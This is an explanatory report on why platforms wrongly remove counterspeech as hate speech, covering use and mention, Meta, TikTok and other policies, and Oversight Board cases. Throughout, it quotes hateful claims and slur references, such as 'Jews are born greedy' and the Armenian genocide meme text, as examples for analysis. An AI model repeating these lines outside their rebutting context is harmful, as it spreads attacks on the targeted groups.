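# How Platforms Mistake Counterspeech for Hate Speech and How to Tell Them Apart

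## What counterspeech is and why it resembles hate speech

Counterspeech is speech that answers hateful speech to rebut, condemn, mock or expose it. Individual users, charities and organised volunteer groups write it, and some of these groups have thousands of members. Social media platforms sometimes remove counterspeech as hate speech because it often repeats the words it opposes.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, give an example of counterspeech that repeats the hate speech it answers (NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of computing that deals with text). One post reads "Jews are born greedy". The reply begins "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes", and goes on to deny any link with how Jews actually handle money. The reply repeats the whole post word for word,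 without quotation marks, and only the surrounding words make it a rebuttal.

Such overlap is common. In 1,826 pairs of harmful claims and rebuttals, some about hated groups and others about misinformation, the same researchers found that the longest run of words shared by claim and rebuttal averaged 3.44 words. Human experts wrote the rebuttals of hate for research datasets, so replies on a real platform may well be messier. But the reason for the overlap applies there too, since it is hard to refute a claim without indicating which claim.

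### Definitions and strategies

Much of the vocabulary for discussing counterspeech comes from Susan Benesch of the Dangerous Speech Project, a nonprofit research team that studies speech likely to set one group violently against another. *Considerations for Successful Counterspeech*, by Benesch, Ruths and colleagues, defines counterspeech as "a direct response to hateful or dangerous speech". The word "direct" excludes counternarrative, which opposes a view in general without replying to anyone in particular. *A Toolkit on Using Counterspeech to Tackle Online Hate Speech*, by the research project The Future of Free Speech, gives the example of a feminist essay as counternarrative to misogyny. Some writers, such as the civil liberties advocate Nadine Strossen, count both as counterspeech.

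A second disagreement, over whether counterspeech has to be civil, matters more to a platform. The survey *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) restricts the term to "non-aggressive, informed textual responses". Most of the definitions in the toolkit have no such condition. If counterspeech has to be civil, an angry reply to a racist does not count, and a moderator has no reason to treat it differently from unprompted abuse. It seems better to define counterspeech by its purpose and judge its manner separately. Cepollaro, Lepoutre and Simpson (2023), in *Counterspeech*, define it by the speaker's intention to counteract harm, whether or not the attempt succeeds. By that definition, a hostile rebuttal, meaning a reply to hate that itself insults, threatens or attacks a group, can still be counterspeech, though it can also break the rules.

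The drawback of this definition is that nobody can read an intention directly from a text. *Dialogues of Dissent* (2025), which labelled hateful tweets and the replies to them, found a similar problem. The researchers could label hate from the tweet alone, but some replies made sense only with outside information.

The standard list of eight counterspeech strategies goes back to *Counterspeech on Twitter* (2016), a field study by Benesch's team for the Dangerous Speech Project. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a slightly revised version of the list with invented replies to one abusive post, "Immigrants are invading and stealing our resources". The samples below come from that paper, except the last, which is a real case from Benesch's guide.

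| Strategy | Sample reply | Does it need the hateful words? |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting facts | "studies show that on the whole migrants contribute more to public finances" | Often, since a correction is clearer when it names the claim |
| Pointing out hypocrisy or contradiction | "Immigrants stealing British resources? A bit rich" | Usually, since it turns the claim back on its author |
| Warning of consequences | "Police will knock on your door." | No |
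| Affiliation (building a bond with the author or the target) | "As a British national, I know life is hard here right now." | No |
| Denouncing | "Stop with the racist and derogatory slurs." | Only when readers have not seen the original |
| Humour and sarcasm | A joke about how the Spanish feel about British holidaymakers | Not in this joke, but parody does |
| Tone, for example a friendly one | "Immigrants strengthen UK society in so many ways" | No |
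| Use of images or other media | An image posted under the hashtag #KillAllMuslims | Often, as with a hashtag or a screenshot |

In January 2015, a Twitter user who was not Muslim posted a short message against the trending hashtag #KillAllMuslims. The message included the hashtag and a link to an image, and other users retweeted it more than 10,000 times. The user had to include the hashtag to reach the people following it, but this meant that the message contained a call for mass murder.

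Some counterspeakers republish the hate in full, a tactic the Dangerous Speech Project calls amplification. In 2015, many people posted racist comments about Maria Julia Coutinho, the first Black weather broadcaster on Brazil's main evening news programme. The women's rights organisation Criola and an advertising firm copied such comments onto billboards in five cities, in the neighbourhoods of the people who had posted them, under a slogan saying that virtual racism has real consequences. Nearly all the text in a photograph of one of those billboards would be hate speech.

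A reply that avoids the hateful words, such as "Police will knock on your door," could still be mistaken for a threat. Benesch and colleagues warn that talk of offline consequences can turn into harassment.

### What platforms forbid

Lawyers and philosophers have not agreed on a single definition of hate speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* follows the legal scholar Robert Post in listing four ways to define it: by the harm it causes, the ideas it conveys, the kinds of words it contains, or its assault on people's dignity. A definition based on words alone would wrongly exclude "Arabs out of France", which contains no slur, and wrongly include a slur that members of the targeted group use among themselves.

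Platforms need rules that reviewers can apply quickly, and these tend to combine three elements: an attack, a protected characteristic and a list of forbidden forms. Meta's *Hateful conduct*, the policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, forbids direct attacks on people rather than on concepts or institutions, so it usually permits an insult to a religion but not the same insult to its believers. The attack must concern a protected characteristic, and Meta's list covers race and ethnicity, caste, national origin, religious affiliation, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability and serious disease. The policy divides the forbidden forms into two tiers. Tier 1 includes comparisons with animals or disease, allegations of serious crime, hopes that people will die, certain historical stereotypes, and slurs. Tier 2 includes calls for exclusion, lesser insults and some kinds of cursing.

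Hateful speech in the everyday sense is broader than this. Meta protects immigrants only against Tier 1 attacks, and it puts allegations of "basic criminality", which would seem to cover stealing, in Tier 2. The sample post "Immigrants are invading and stealing our resources" would therefore probably stay up. Many people would still want to answer it, and a reply that attacked the author's nationality could be the only post in the thread to break the rules.

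Platforms also mistake rebuttals for hate speech largely because they define it by a list of forbidden forms. A reply that quotes a post comparing a people to rats contains the same comparison. Meta does allow users to repeat hateful words to condemn them, if their intention is clear.

### Use, mention and stance

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. In "Jim went to Paris", the writer uses the name to talk about a man. In "'Jim' has three letters", the writer mentions the name to talk about the word itself (*Quotation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005). The distinction also applies to whole sentences. A user who posts "Jews are born greedy" uses the sentence to make an accusation. A user who posts "My teacher told us that Jews are born greedy, and nobody objected" mentions the accusation and reports who made it.

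Quotation marks are an unreliable sign that words are being mentioned rather than used. Speech has no obvious equivalent for them, and people typing quickly leave them out. Gligorić and colleagues cite a comment of the form "I deleted the [group] are dumb comment", whose author plainly removed someone else's comment. Quotation marks can also surround words the writer is using, because a writer can use and mention the same words at once. Someone who posts that his uncle is right to call Jews "born greedy" is both quoting his uncle and making the accusation himself.

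Classifying a post that mentions hateful words also requires knowing its stance, meaning whether it endorses, opposes or is neutral toward the words it repeats. The post "As my grandfather used to say, Jews are born greedy. Wise man." endorses the claim it quotes, so it is as hateful as the bare claim. If a platform exempted every quotation, its author could easily get around the rule.

A reply that opposes hate speech can itself be hateful. For example, a user might reply that only the filthy people of some other country would call Jews greedy. This is a hostile rebuttal, because it opposes the attack on Jews but also attacks the people of that country.

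### Other speech that runs the same risk

Journalists, researchers, teachers, lawyers and people describing what has happened to them sometimes repeat hateful words. Their speech also risks removal, but its purpose differs from that of counterspeech. A news report that quotes a politician's slur, for example, informs readers about the politician. It is usually neutral and need not respond to anyone.

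Testimony by victims differs in that the speaker was the target of the attack. A woman might post the exact words that a stranger shouted at her on a bus. She may not condemn them, since her friends will assume she objects. A rule that protects only explicit condemnation would not protect her post.

The distinction between use and mention doesn't help with reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use without contempt, often as a sign of camaraderie or pride. The speaker is using the word, but its meaning changes because of who is speaking, to whom and in what spirit. Cepollaro and colleagues treat reclamation as an in-between form of counterspeech, because it rejects the insulting use of a word while establishing a positive one.

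These cases are hard to judge even for members of the targeted group. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and female annotators whether posts containing slurs against their own communities should be reported as hate speech, using 100 posts for each of three slurs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. Only 21 people completed the task, and the researchers recruited them through networks for people working in AI, so the exact figures may not carry over to other groups. Still, agreement this close to chance suggests that platforms can't count on a reviewer from the targeted community to supply the right answer.

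### The path of a post and its two errors

Large platforms moderate posts in broadly the same way, though the details differ. The process starts when another user reports a post or when a detector, software that estimates how likely a post is to be hate speech, flags it. If the detector's score is high enough, the platform may remove the post automatically. Less certain cases and many reported posts go to a human reviewer, who applies the written rules.

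After a removal, the platform normally notifies the author, who can appeal to have a person or software review the decision. Users of Meta's services can then appeal to the Oversight Board, which Meta funds through a trust and which reviews a small number of the company's decisions. Meanwhile, the removal may have added a strike to the author's account, and enough strikes lead to restrictions or suspension.

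Context can be lost early in this process. A detector that scores a reply without the post above it, or a reviewer who sees only the reply, lacks the information that would identify it as a reply.

A wrongful removal (a false positive) takes down a post that the rules allow, while missed hate (a false negative) is a post that the rules forbid but the platform leaves up. Only a wrongful removal reliably leads to a notice and an author with a grievance. When a platform misses hate, the target may never know that anyone examined the post, although on some platforms a user who reported it can ask for another review.

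Reducing wrongful removals tends to increase the amount of hate speech a detector misses, and vice versa, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a detector scores posts from 0 to 1 and gives 0.92 to "Jews are born greedy", 0.85 to a rebuttal that quotes it, and 0.60 to a third post that makes the same accusation through hints. A platform that removes everything above 0.8 takes down the original and the rebuttal but misses the third post. Raising the threshold to 0.9 keeps the rebuttal up, but any hateful post that scores 0.87 now stays up too. Lowering it to 0.5 removes the third post, but also the rebuttal. No threshold gets all three right, because the rebuttal scores higher than one of the hateful posts.

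Raising a detector's threshold never adds to the posts that the platform removes. The false-positive rate, which is the share of permitted posts that the detector wrongly labels as hate, therefore falls or stays the same, while the share of hate that the platform misses rises or stays the same. Written rules also have a kind of threshold. Meta reserves the right to remove a quoted slur when the author's intention is unclear, which makes removal more likely in doubtful cases.

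Gligorić and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they asked two OpenAI models, both now long out of date, to tell use from mention in hateful claims and rebuttals to them. GPT-3.5-turbo mistook mentions for uses 6.82% of the time and uses for mentions 20% of the time. GPT-4 made the first error 20% of the time and the second 4.44% of the time. The margins of error were several points either way, and the two models had similar average error rates. On the separate task of labelling hate speech, though, GPT-4 did slightly better on both kinds of error. Unlike moving a threshold, improving the detector can lower both error rates at once.

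## Writing a rule that exempts rebuttals

A reviewer who recognises a rebuttal can leave it up only if the rules permit it. Most platforms ban specific forms of speech, such as comparing people to animals, so a platform that wants to allow rebuttals has to add an exception that permits otherwise forbidden words for a stated purpose. The drafters have to decide which purposes count, how reviewers can recognise them, and what happens when the purpose is unclear.

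### The exceptions at five platforms

In late November 2026, Meta's policy allowed people to repeat slurs, or hateful things that others had said, to condemn or report them. It also allowed slurs that people apply to themselves or use "in an empowering way", and satire that attributes the offending words to someone else in order to mock or criticise them. The policy did not use the word "counterspeech". These exceptions applied only "where the speaker's intention is clear".

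In a 2025 submission to the legislature of Jersey, TikTok listed counterspeech among its public interest exceptions, along with documentary, educational, scientific, satirical and artistic content. TikTok may still keep an exempt post out of the recommended feed or put a label or warning screen on it. TikTok's 2023 principles, which Gligorić and colleagues quote, banned "retaliatory harassment" but not "non-harassing counter speech". Under the rules of TikTok (2024), a post that quotes a hateful organisation or individual "must make clear that there is no intent to promote it". These details describe the period before 24 September 2026, when TikTok planned to bring in new guidelines, according to a notice that a policy-tracking site reproduced in *Community Guidelines* (2026).

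YouTube, X and Reddit do not name counterspeech in their rules, so readers have to infer more about whether it is allowed. YouTube's hate speech policy exempts educational, documentary, scientific and artistic material, and it requires educational videos to supply the context in the video itself. When YouTube tightened that policy in June 2019, it said that videos aiming to condemn or expose hate could stay up. X's hateful conduct policy, as revised in 2023, lists no exempt purposes. X does say there that a post may look hateful in isolation but not within its conversation, and gives reclaimed slurs as the example. Reddit's rule, which dates from June 2020, bans users and communities that promote hate based on identity or vulnerability. Someone who quotes a hateful post to condemn it is not promoting hate, so the word "promote" in effect exempts them. All three companies edit these pages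 from time to time, so anyone relying on the wording should check the current text.

| Platform and date of text | Counterspeech named? | Exempt purposes | Who must show the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, November 2026 | No | Condemning or reporting; self-referential or empowering use; satire | The intention has to be clear, from whatever source |
| TikTok, 2025 | Yes | Counterspeech, documentary, education, science, satire, art | In 2024, the user, when quoting a hateful figure |
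| YouTube, 2019 | No | Education, documentary, science, art; condemning or exposing hate, by announcement | The uploader, for educational videos |
| X, 2023 | No | None listed; X considers context | Unspecified |
| Reddit, 2020 | No | None listed; the rule covers only promoting hate | Unspecified |

A platform can encourage counterspeech without exempting it from its hate speech rules. *HATEPRISM* (Rizwan, Yimam and colleagues, 2025) compared the rules of 14 countries and 14 platforms with 38 papers that present hate speech datasets. Nine of the platforms (64%) encourage counterspeech and "detoxification", which means rewriting a message in less offensive words. The researchers asked about encouragement, and a platform could urge users to answer hate and still remove an answer that quotes it. Only 43% of the countries regulate online hate speech at all, and 21% encourage counterspeech or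 detoxification.

The same survey found that only three of the 38 dataset papers (8%) matched the rules of the platforms that supplied their data. The researchers scored the documents themselves, so another team might count differently. But if the figure is roughly right, a detector trained on a typical public dataset learns a definition of hate that no platform enforces, and is unlikely to learn platforms' exceptions.

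### The Violence Against Women cases

Meta's exception covers people who repeat someone else's words. The Oversight Board's *Violence against women* (2023) concerns two Instagram posts that needed an exception even though they didn't repeat anyone's words. One user in Sweden published both, and Meta removed them as hate speech against men.

In the first, a woman with a disguised voice describes a violent relationship. The caption gives a helpline number, mentions the International Day for the Elimination of Violence against Women and criticises a culture of blaming victims. It also contains the sentence "men murder, rape and abuse women mentally and physically", followed by "all the time, every day". A detector flagged the post, two reviewers judged that it broke the rules, and Meta added a strike to the account. Meta restored the post only after the Board selected the case.

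In the second, a woman says that she is a man-hater but does not hate all men. She explains that she is condemning violence against women and that the hatred comes from fear. She points out that most snakes are harmless, but people fear snakes in general because some are venomous. Meta removed this video after users reported it, and stood by the removal when the Board took the case.

Both posts condemn violence, and the second also condemns misogyny, but neither is counterspeech in the narrow sense of a reply to a hateful message. Still, the first removal clearly shows how a rule can force the people who apply it to make a mistake.

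At the time, Meta's policy forbade "unqualified behavioral statements" that described a protected group as violent or sexual criminals. Internal guidelines defined an unqualified statement as one that explicitly attributes the behaviour to all or most of the group. Meta permitted qualified statements, which use statistics, refer to individuals or describe direct experience. "Men murder, rape and abuse women" fits neither definition well, because the bare word "men" doesn't specify how many. Meta had told reviewers to remove posts in doubtful cases like this unless users had made clear which kind of statement they were making, so a reviewer who followed the instructions would have removed it.

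The exception did not help the user, because at the time it covered sharing someone else's hate speech to condemn it or raise awareness, and the user had not shared any. Meta conceded this but told the Board that the policy was "designed to allow room for raising awareness of gender-based violence". The Board found no clear guidance to that effect in the public rules or the instructions to reviewers. When the Board asked for guidance that would have led a reviewer to the right answer, Meta sent confidential material about elements irrelevant to the case.

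Meta's explanation for restoring the post showed that its specialists had relied on a kind of evidence the original reviewers were not free to use. The company cited the helpline, the International Day, the user's request that people share the post and her "clear intent to raise awareness of violence against women". But it also told the Board that ordinary reviewers generally have no discretion to consider intent, because "divining intent for hate speech invites subjectivity, bias, and inequitable enforcement".

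The Board read each post as a whole and overturned both removals. Some members thought the sentence in the first post was plainly unqualified. Some thought the second post expressed contempt for men, and of these, a few wanted it to stay down while others would have restored it because it posed no risk of imminent harm. The members also disagreed about whether the worldwide prevalence of violence against women should affect how a reviewer reads such a sentence, and the majority did not rely on that prevalence in reaching its view. A better-written rule would probably have kept the first post up. The second is a harder case because the word "man-hater" suggests that the author may hate men, and reasonable reviewers could differ under any rule.

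In two of its four recommendations, the Board asked Meta to add an exception to the public policy for condemning and raising awareness of gender-based violence, and to give reviewers guidance on qualified statements, including the signs that justify an exemption. In the other two, it asked Meta to consider sending appeals to different reviewers and to publish the penalties for strikes on Instagram.

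In its reply, *First Bundled Case About Violence Against Women* (2023), Meta agreed to implement both drafting recommendations "in part", promising to consider ways of stating the allowance publicly and to explore more nuanced guidance. More than three years later, the public policy still has no exception for gender-based violence. Between the Board's decision and the January 2025 rewrite, Meta also changed the general exception to cover sharing hate speech to "report on it" instead of to "raise awareness" of it. Reporting fits what journalists do better than what survivors do, so the change moved the public wording away from what the Board had asked for.

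### What Meta changed in January 2025

In January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, Meta rewrote the whole policy, renamed it from "hate speech" to "hateful conduct", and changed its enforcement practice. The exception kept the same purposes, which were condemning, reporting, and self-referential or empowering use, and the same warning that "where intention is unclear, we may remove content".

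The old text allowed such speech but went on to "require people to clearly indicate their intent". The new text requires only that the intention be clear. At least on paper, users no longer have to announce it, and a reviewer could infer it from a reply's position under a hateful post or from the content of a linked article. This should help counterspeakers who are sarcastic or in a hurry. How much it helps depends on the instructions reviewers receive, because the public text does not list the clues that make an intention clear, and Meta kept its discretion to remove doubtful posts.

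The list of forbidden forms changed much more. According to Meta's published revisions, the company deleted the bans on admitting to intolerance and on statements such as "I hate" or "I don't respect" a protected group. It moved general allegations of criminality, such as calling a people thieves, from the severe tier to the lesser one. It also began allowing allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation.

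When a policy bans fewer kinds of speech, fewer rebuttals need an exception. Meta removed the second Swedish post under a ban on admitting to intolerance that no longer exists. The first post is still at risk because calling the members of a group violent criminals remains a severe violation. Meta does not protect groups described as having committed violent or sexual crimes, so "men who rape" is not a protected group, but it is unclear whether this exclusion also covers "men rape."

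Deleting a prohibition is a poor way to protect rebuttals, though, because it protects the original posts equally. A man who sincerely writes that he hates an ethnic group gains the same protection as the Swedish user. Wrongful removals and missed hate may both fall when measured against the new rule, even if reviewers and detectors are no better at telling a rebuttal from an attack.

Critics mostly objected to the new permissions. Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University who studies content moderation, told The Intercept (2025) that presenting the new rules as more neutral than the old ones was "a farce and a lie". The Oversight Board later asked Meta to identify how the changes might harm LGBTQIA+ people, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board criticizes company's 'hastily announced' hate speech policy changes*. Meta declined to commit to any substantive change to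 its rules, according to Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'*.

### The drafting choices

A platform can ban listed words outright, or ban them only when the author uses them to attack. With an outright ban, two reviewers will usually reach the same result in a few seconds, and users can know in advance what will happen. Meta's worry about "divining intent" is also serious, since a reviewer who guesses at motives may be more generous to people like himself. But an outright ban treats an exact quotation in a rebuttal the same as the original.

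Since at least 2017, women have posted phrases such as "men are trash" in protest and objected when Facebook removed them. In 2019 Mark Zuckerberg defended the removals by saying that a policy recognising differences in power between groups would be hard to enforce. An exception based on the author's purpose avoids that difficulty, because reviewers can judge what the author is doing with the words in the same way whichever group the words concern.

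The two approaches also work well together, with the list flagging posts for review and each post's purpose determining what happens to it. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) describes a similar process, which starts from keyword lists and then uses language software to interpret the context of words that are not violations in themselves. TikTok removes posts automatically only in the clearest cases.

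Requiring posters to state their intention puts the burden on the only people who know it, and a few words are usually enough. It also helps readers, who might otherwise take a quotation at face value. Meta has published advice on wording counterspeech so that it isn't mistaken for hate, as Gligorić and colleagues note. But the advice is in guidelines for publishers and creators, and a teenager answering abuse under her own photograph will not have read them. Parody stops working if the author has to explain it, and a woman repeating what a stranger shouted at her may see no reason to add that she disapproved.

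A middle course is to infer a post's purpose only from evidence that a second reviewer could check. TikTok did this in 2024 for doxxing, the malicious publication of someone's personal information. Because "intent can be subjective", the company looked at "objective indicators" such as captions and hashtags. Meta cited the same kind of clues in the first Swedish case. A reviewer can check whether a caption includes a helpline number without guessing what the author "is really saying", so publishing a list of such clues would answer much of Meta's objection.

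Suppose a reviewer can't tell whether a post is hate or a rebuttal. Let *p* be the probability that it is hate, *H* the harm of leaving hate up, and *C* the harm of removing a rebuttal. Removing the post does less expected harm when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the platform should remove the post when it is more likely than not to be hate. If leaving hate up is three times as harmful as removing a rebuttal, the platform should remove the post when *p* is above 25%.

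Nobody can measure *H* and *C* precisely, but the formula shows that a default of removing every unclear post makes sense only if missing hate is always far worse than wrongly removing a post. That is plausible when the post might be expressing a hope that people die, but much less so when it might be calling them lazy. A platform that already sorts its prohibitions by severity, as Meta does, could set a different default for each tier.

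A platform could also respond without removing the post, for example with labels or warning screens, as TikTok does. The UN's expert on freedom of expression has urged companies to consider alternatives to deletion, and the Oversight Board has relied on that advice. But keeping a post out of recommendations is harsher than it sounds, because counterspeech often works by reaching strangers. The message posted against #KillAllMuslims would have achieved little if only its author's followers had seen it.

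A rule that exempts rebuttals needs both a principle and examples. The principle covers cases the drafters did not foresee, while the examples settle common cases quickly and give reviewers something to compare a post with. Each failed without the other in the Swedish cases, where Meta's written exception was specific but too narrow, and its broader principle about gender-based violence existed only in what it told the Board. BandLab, a smaller platform for musicians, uses both in its rule *Hate Speech or Ideology*. The rule generally permits content whose "primary purpose is to inform, report, or express opinion rather than promote hatred", and lists examples, including satire and counterspeech that clearly criticise hateful beliefs. Pairing a permitted quotation with a forbidden one that shares most of its words would be better still. Writing exceptions down matters more as platforms hand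 decisions to language models, as TikTok has started to do, because a model that applies a written rule cannot be expected to supply an exception its drafters left out.

### Can hateful users hide behind the exception?

Once a platform publishes a purpose exception, hateful users know how to word their posts to claim it. One might post a page of antisemitic claims under the caption "Sharing this to condemn it". Another might write "I don't agree with the people who say this, but Jews are born greedy."

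The second post is easy to deal with if the drafters have limited the exception to repeated words, because the accusation after "but" is the author's own and the exception does not cover it. Meta took this position in 2023, when it explained that it would remove a post condemning gender-based violence if the post also directly attacked people because of a protected characteristic. Under the same limit, the exception does not cover hostile rebuttals.

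The first post needs a further provision that a disclaimer is evidence of purpose but never proof, since the rest of the post can confirm or contradict it. The Swedish user's statement that she did not hate all men persuaded most of the Board because everything else in the video supported it. Someone who says he has nothing against Jews and then spends three paragraphs calling them greedy has contradicted his own disclaimer.

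The objection applies most strongly to rules that demand an explicit statement. Such rules are designed to accept a set formula, so a hateful user who adds a short disclaimer keeps his post, while an angry counterspeaker who adds none loses hers. Cheating is harder, though still possible, when moderators infer a post's purpose from several clues. Any exception for rebuttals will have to allow a bare quotation with a short condemnation, even though some people who post one will enjoy what they quote.

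A harder version of the objection concerns posts that condemn a group's violence in the poster's own words. If a platform permits "men murder, rape and abuse women", a user can replace "men" with "immigrants", add the helpline number and say that he too is raising awareness of violence against women. The Board responded by protecting such speech only where it does "not create an environment of intimidation or promote offline violence". That test could separate the two posts in many settings, but reviewers applying it must make the kind of judgement about social context on which the Board's own members could not agree.

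A rule that combined these choices might read as follows:

> You may repeat hateful words in order to rebut, condemn, mock, expose or report them, or to describe what someone said or did to you. You do not have to state that you disagree. We look at the whole post, including its caption, its links and the post it answers. This exception covers only the words you repeat, not your own attacks on people because of a protected characteristic, even if you add a disclaimer. If your purpose is still unclear, we remove the post only if the words fall in our most severe category.

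This draft deliberately leaves out posts like the first Swedish one, which don't repeat anyone else's words. They need a separate clause on general statements about a group's violence, with paired examples so reviewers know what to do when the sentence is about "immigrants" instead of "men".

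## Judging whether a single post attacks a group or answers an attack

Even with a well-drafted exception, a reviewer still has to decide whether a particular post falls under it. Reviewers have got this wrong even when the author's purpose was plain, and the Oversight Board has explained several of these mistakes in detail. Judges have faced the same problem in cases about a television interview and crossed-out swastikas.

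### Five questions for the reviewer

The procedure below combines reasoning from four Oversight Board decisions and two court judgments. The last question doesn't come directly from any of them, but it follows from a rule that exempts only the words a user repeats.

1. Whose words are hateful, the author's or someone else's? The other speaker may be a relative, a government, a historical figure or the user whose post this one answers.
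2. What marks the words as someone else's? Quotation marks, a name, a screenshot, a cut in a video or a familiar meme format can all do this, and so can the position of a reply under the post it repeats. No particular marker is essential.
3. What stance does the whole post take towards those words? The reviewer needs the caption, every image, the full video and the thread, and should check when and where the author posted.
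4. Whom do the author's own words attack? An insult to a speaker, an idea or a government is not hate speech. An insult to people because of a protected characteristic is.
5. What remains if the reviewer takes out the quoted part? If the rest would break the rules by itself, the exception cannot save it.

A post stays up if the hateful words belong to someone else, the author opposes or merely reports them, and the author's own words attack no protected group. It comes down if the author endorses the words or adds a forbidden attack. If the author's stance is still unclear after all five questions, the platform's default for doubtful posts applies.

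Removing the quotation is a quick test, but it works only alongside the question about stance. The post that calls a grandfather wise for saying that Jews are born greedy contains nothing hateful once the quoted claim is gone. The test instead catches authors who condemn one attack while making another. That problem is real. When *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) deleted block quotes from counterspeech and replaced common slurs with "person", the counterspeech's toxicity scores barely changed.

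### Quoting hate to expose it

In August 2021 an Indigenous North American artist posted a photograph of a wampum belt, a traditional art form in which woven shells record stories and agreements. The belt's title, in quotation marks, was "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man", a phrase from Richard Henry Pratt, the army officer who established the first federal boarding school for Native Americans. The belt is about the unmarked graves whose discovery at a former residential school for Indigenous children in Kamloops, Canada, had become public that May. The artist described each image, apologised to survivors for any pain, and said the work's "sole purpose" was to raise awareness.

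One of Meta's detectors flagged the post as possible hate speech with low confidence. Another predicted that many people would see it, so the system sent it to a human reviewer, who removed it. The artist appealed, and a second reviewer upheld the removal. No user had reported the post. Meta admitted the error after the Oversight Board selected the case, but it could not explain why two people had made the same mistake, because its reviewers do not record their reasons.

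In its *Wampum belt* decision, the Oversight Board called the post a clear example of counterspeech. It thought the quotation marks "should have given a reviewer pause". The description showed that the artist identified with the victims, and the comments showed that readers had understood this. The Board added that the artist did not need to state a purpose, because the whole post made it clear.

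Meta and the Board disagreed slightly about what reviewers needed to know. Meta said they didn't need to recognise Pratt's phrase, because the artist had explained the purpose in the post. The Board noted that both reviewers worked in the Asia-Pacific region and might have known little about the oppression of Indigenous peoples in North America. Meta was probably right about this post, since the explanation was enough for someone who didn't know the phrase. A post with the same title but no explanation would have needed a reviewer who knew the history. The Board asked Meta to measure how accurately its reviewers apply the exceptions.

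Reading the post without the title removes any remaining doubt that it answers an attack. The other phrases on the belt include "Theft of the Innocent" and "Bring Our Children Home". The harshest, "Evil Posing as Saviours", presumably refers to the people who ran the schools, and the artist attacks them for what they did.

Videos can be harder to judge because the condemnation may come after the hate. In January 2023, an Instagram user in Turkey posted a clip of the rapper Ye, formerly Kanye West, saying that he liked Hitler and that Hitler had not killed six million Jews. The video then cuts to a man, apparently a television reporter, who responds with outrage and describes how members of his family died in the Holocaust. Meta removed the post for Holocaust denial and praise of Hitler. It reversed the decision when the Oversight Board raised the case, agreeing that the second part of the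 video clearly condemned the first.

The case in the Oversight Board's *Responding to antisemitism* is easy to judge for anyone who watches the video to the end. The caption, translated from Turkish, was "TV reporter responds to Kanye West", which is neutral but shows a reviewer that the video contains two speakers and that one is answering the other. The Forward's *Meta’s Oversight Board urges improved distinction between hate speech and criticism* attributes the mistake to Meta's detection system. The Board's short summary decision does not specify whether a person or software judged the video, or how much of it they examined.

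### The Two Buttons meme

The Board's members disagreed about a meme that a user in the United States posted as a Facebook comment in December 2020. The original cartoon shows a sweating man choosing between two red buttons. The user replaced the man's face with a Turkish flag and labelled the buttons "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it". A "thinking face" emoji appeared above the picture.

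Two moderators removed the comment under different rules, one for hate speech and the other for cruelty towards victims. On appeal, Facebook settled on hate speech. It decided that the button denying the genocide didn't break that policy, but that the other button did because it called all Armenians criminals. It didn't apply the exception for condemning hate because it was unclear whether the sweating figure was condemning the statements or embracing them.

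In its 2021 *"Two buttons" meme* decision, a majority of the Oversight Board disagreed with Facebook's removal of a comment containing a meme about the Armenian genocide. The meme showed a cartoon character, with a Turkish flag for a face, choosing between two buttons labeled "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it." People use this format to expose a contradiction between two positions, and seldom to recommend either. The flag attributed both statements to the Turkish government, which denies the genocide, and the comment included a thinking-face emoji, which people often use sarcastically. The majority concluded that the user was mocking a government that denies the killings and justifies them at the same time, and that removing the comment would do nothing to protect Armenians. They also argued that satire loses much of its effect if its author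 has to announce the intention.

The minority found the user's intention too unclear. They accepted that satire deserves protection and that ambiguity is part of it, but they thought the post should make clear whether its target was the Turkish government or the Armenian people. When a joke is not obvious, they wanted the author to make its purpose explicit. The user's appeal mentioned the "irony of a particular historical event" but did not explain the irony. The minority also stressed the injury to people whose ancestors died in the genocide, and the risk of encouraging discrimination against Armenians.

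The majority's reading is better. Someone who wanted to spread either claim would have little reason to pair it with a claim that contradicts it, or to show Turkey sweating over the choice. But that reading depends on knowing the meme and the history. A reviewer who had never seen the cartoon would have had only a flag, an emoji and two vicious sentences to go on. The thread provided no useful context, since the comment appeared under a picture of a person in a niqab with the words "Not all prisoners are behind bars".

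After the decision, Meta restated on its page about the case, *Comment related to Armenian people and the Armenian genocide* (2023), that it does not allow hate speech "even in the context of satire". This does not address whose words they are. If the buttons attribute the statements to a government to ridicule it, the user has not attacked Armenians, so the post is not hate speech and does not need a satire exception. Meta has since published its satire exception and, according to its *Adding Context to User Appeals*, committed to letting users claim an exception when they appeal.

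### The Argentine poem

Attribution does not help with every innocent post that contains a slur. In January 2025, days after President Javier Milei of Argentina criticised "radical feminism" and the "LGBT agenda" in a speech, an Instagram user published a poem in a single post with several images. The poem attacks the government's policies and the apathy of people who don't feel affected by them. The second image suggests that the reader may be indifferent because they are not a "puto, trava, woman, retiree or a student". The first two words are slurs for gay men and trans women, although some people in those groups have reclaimed them.

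A detector flagged the second image, and Meta's system showed a reviewer only that image. The reviewer removed it and left the other seven in place. Meta added a strike to the account, and another reviewer upheld the removal on appeal. The fourth image also contained one of the slurs, but the detector missed it. Meta reversed the decision after the Board had selected the case and Meta's policy specialists had read all eight images.

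The poet quotes nobody, so the reason to keep the poem up comes from whom the words attack, not from attribution. In *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina*, the Oversight Board explained that the slurs do not target a person or a group. The poet uses them to criticise the government's policies and people's indifference to those policies. The Board conceded that the poem fitted no exception neatly, because Meta's internal guidance required the poet to condemn the slurs themselves and the poet never did, but it found that the poem touched on the exceptions for condemnation and for empowering use.

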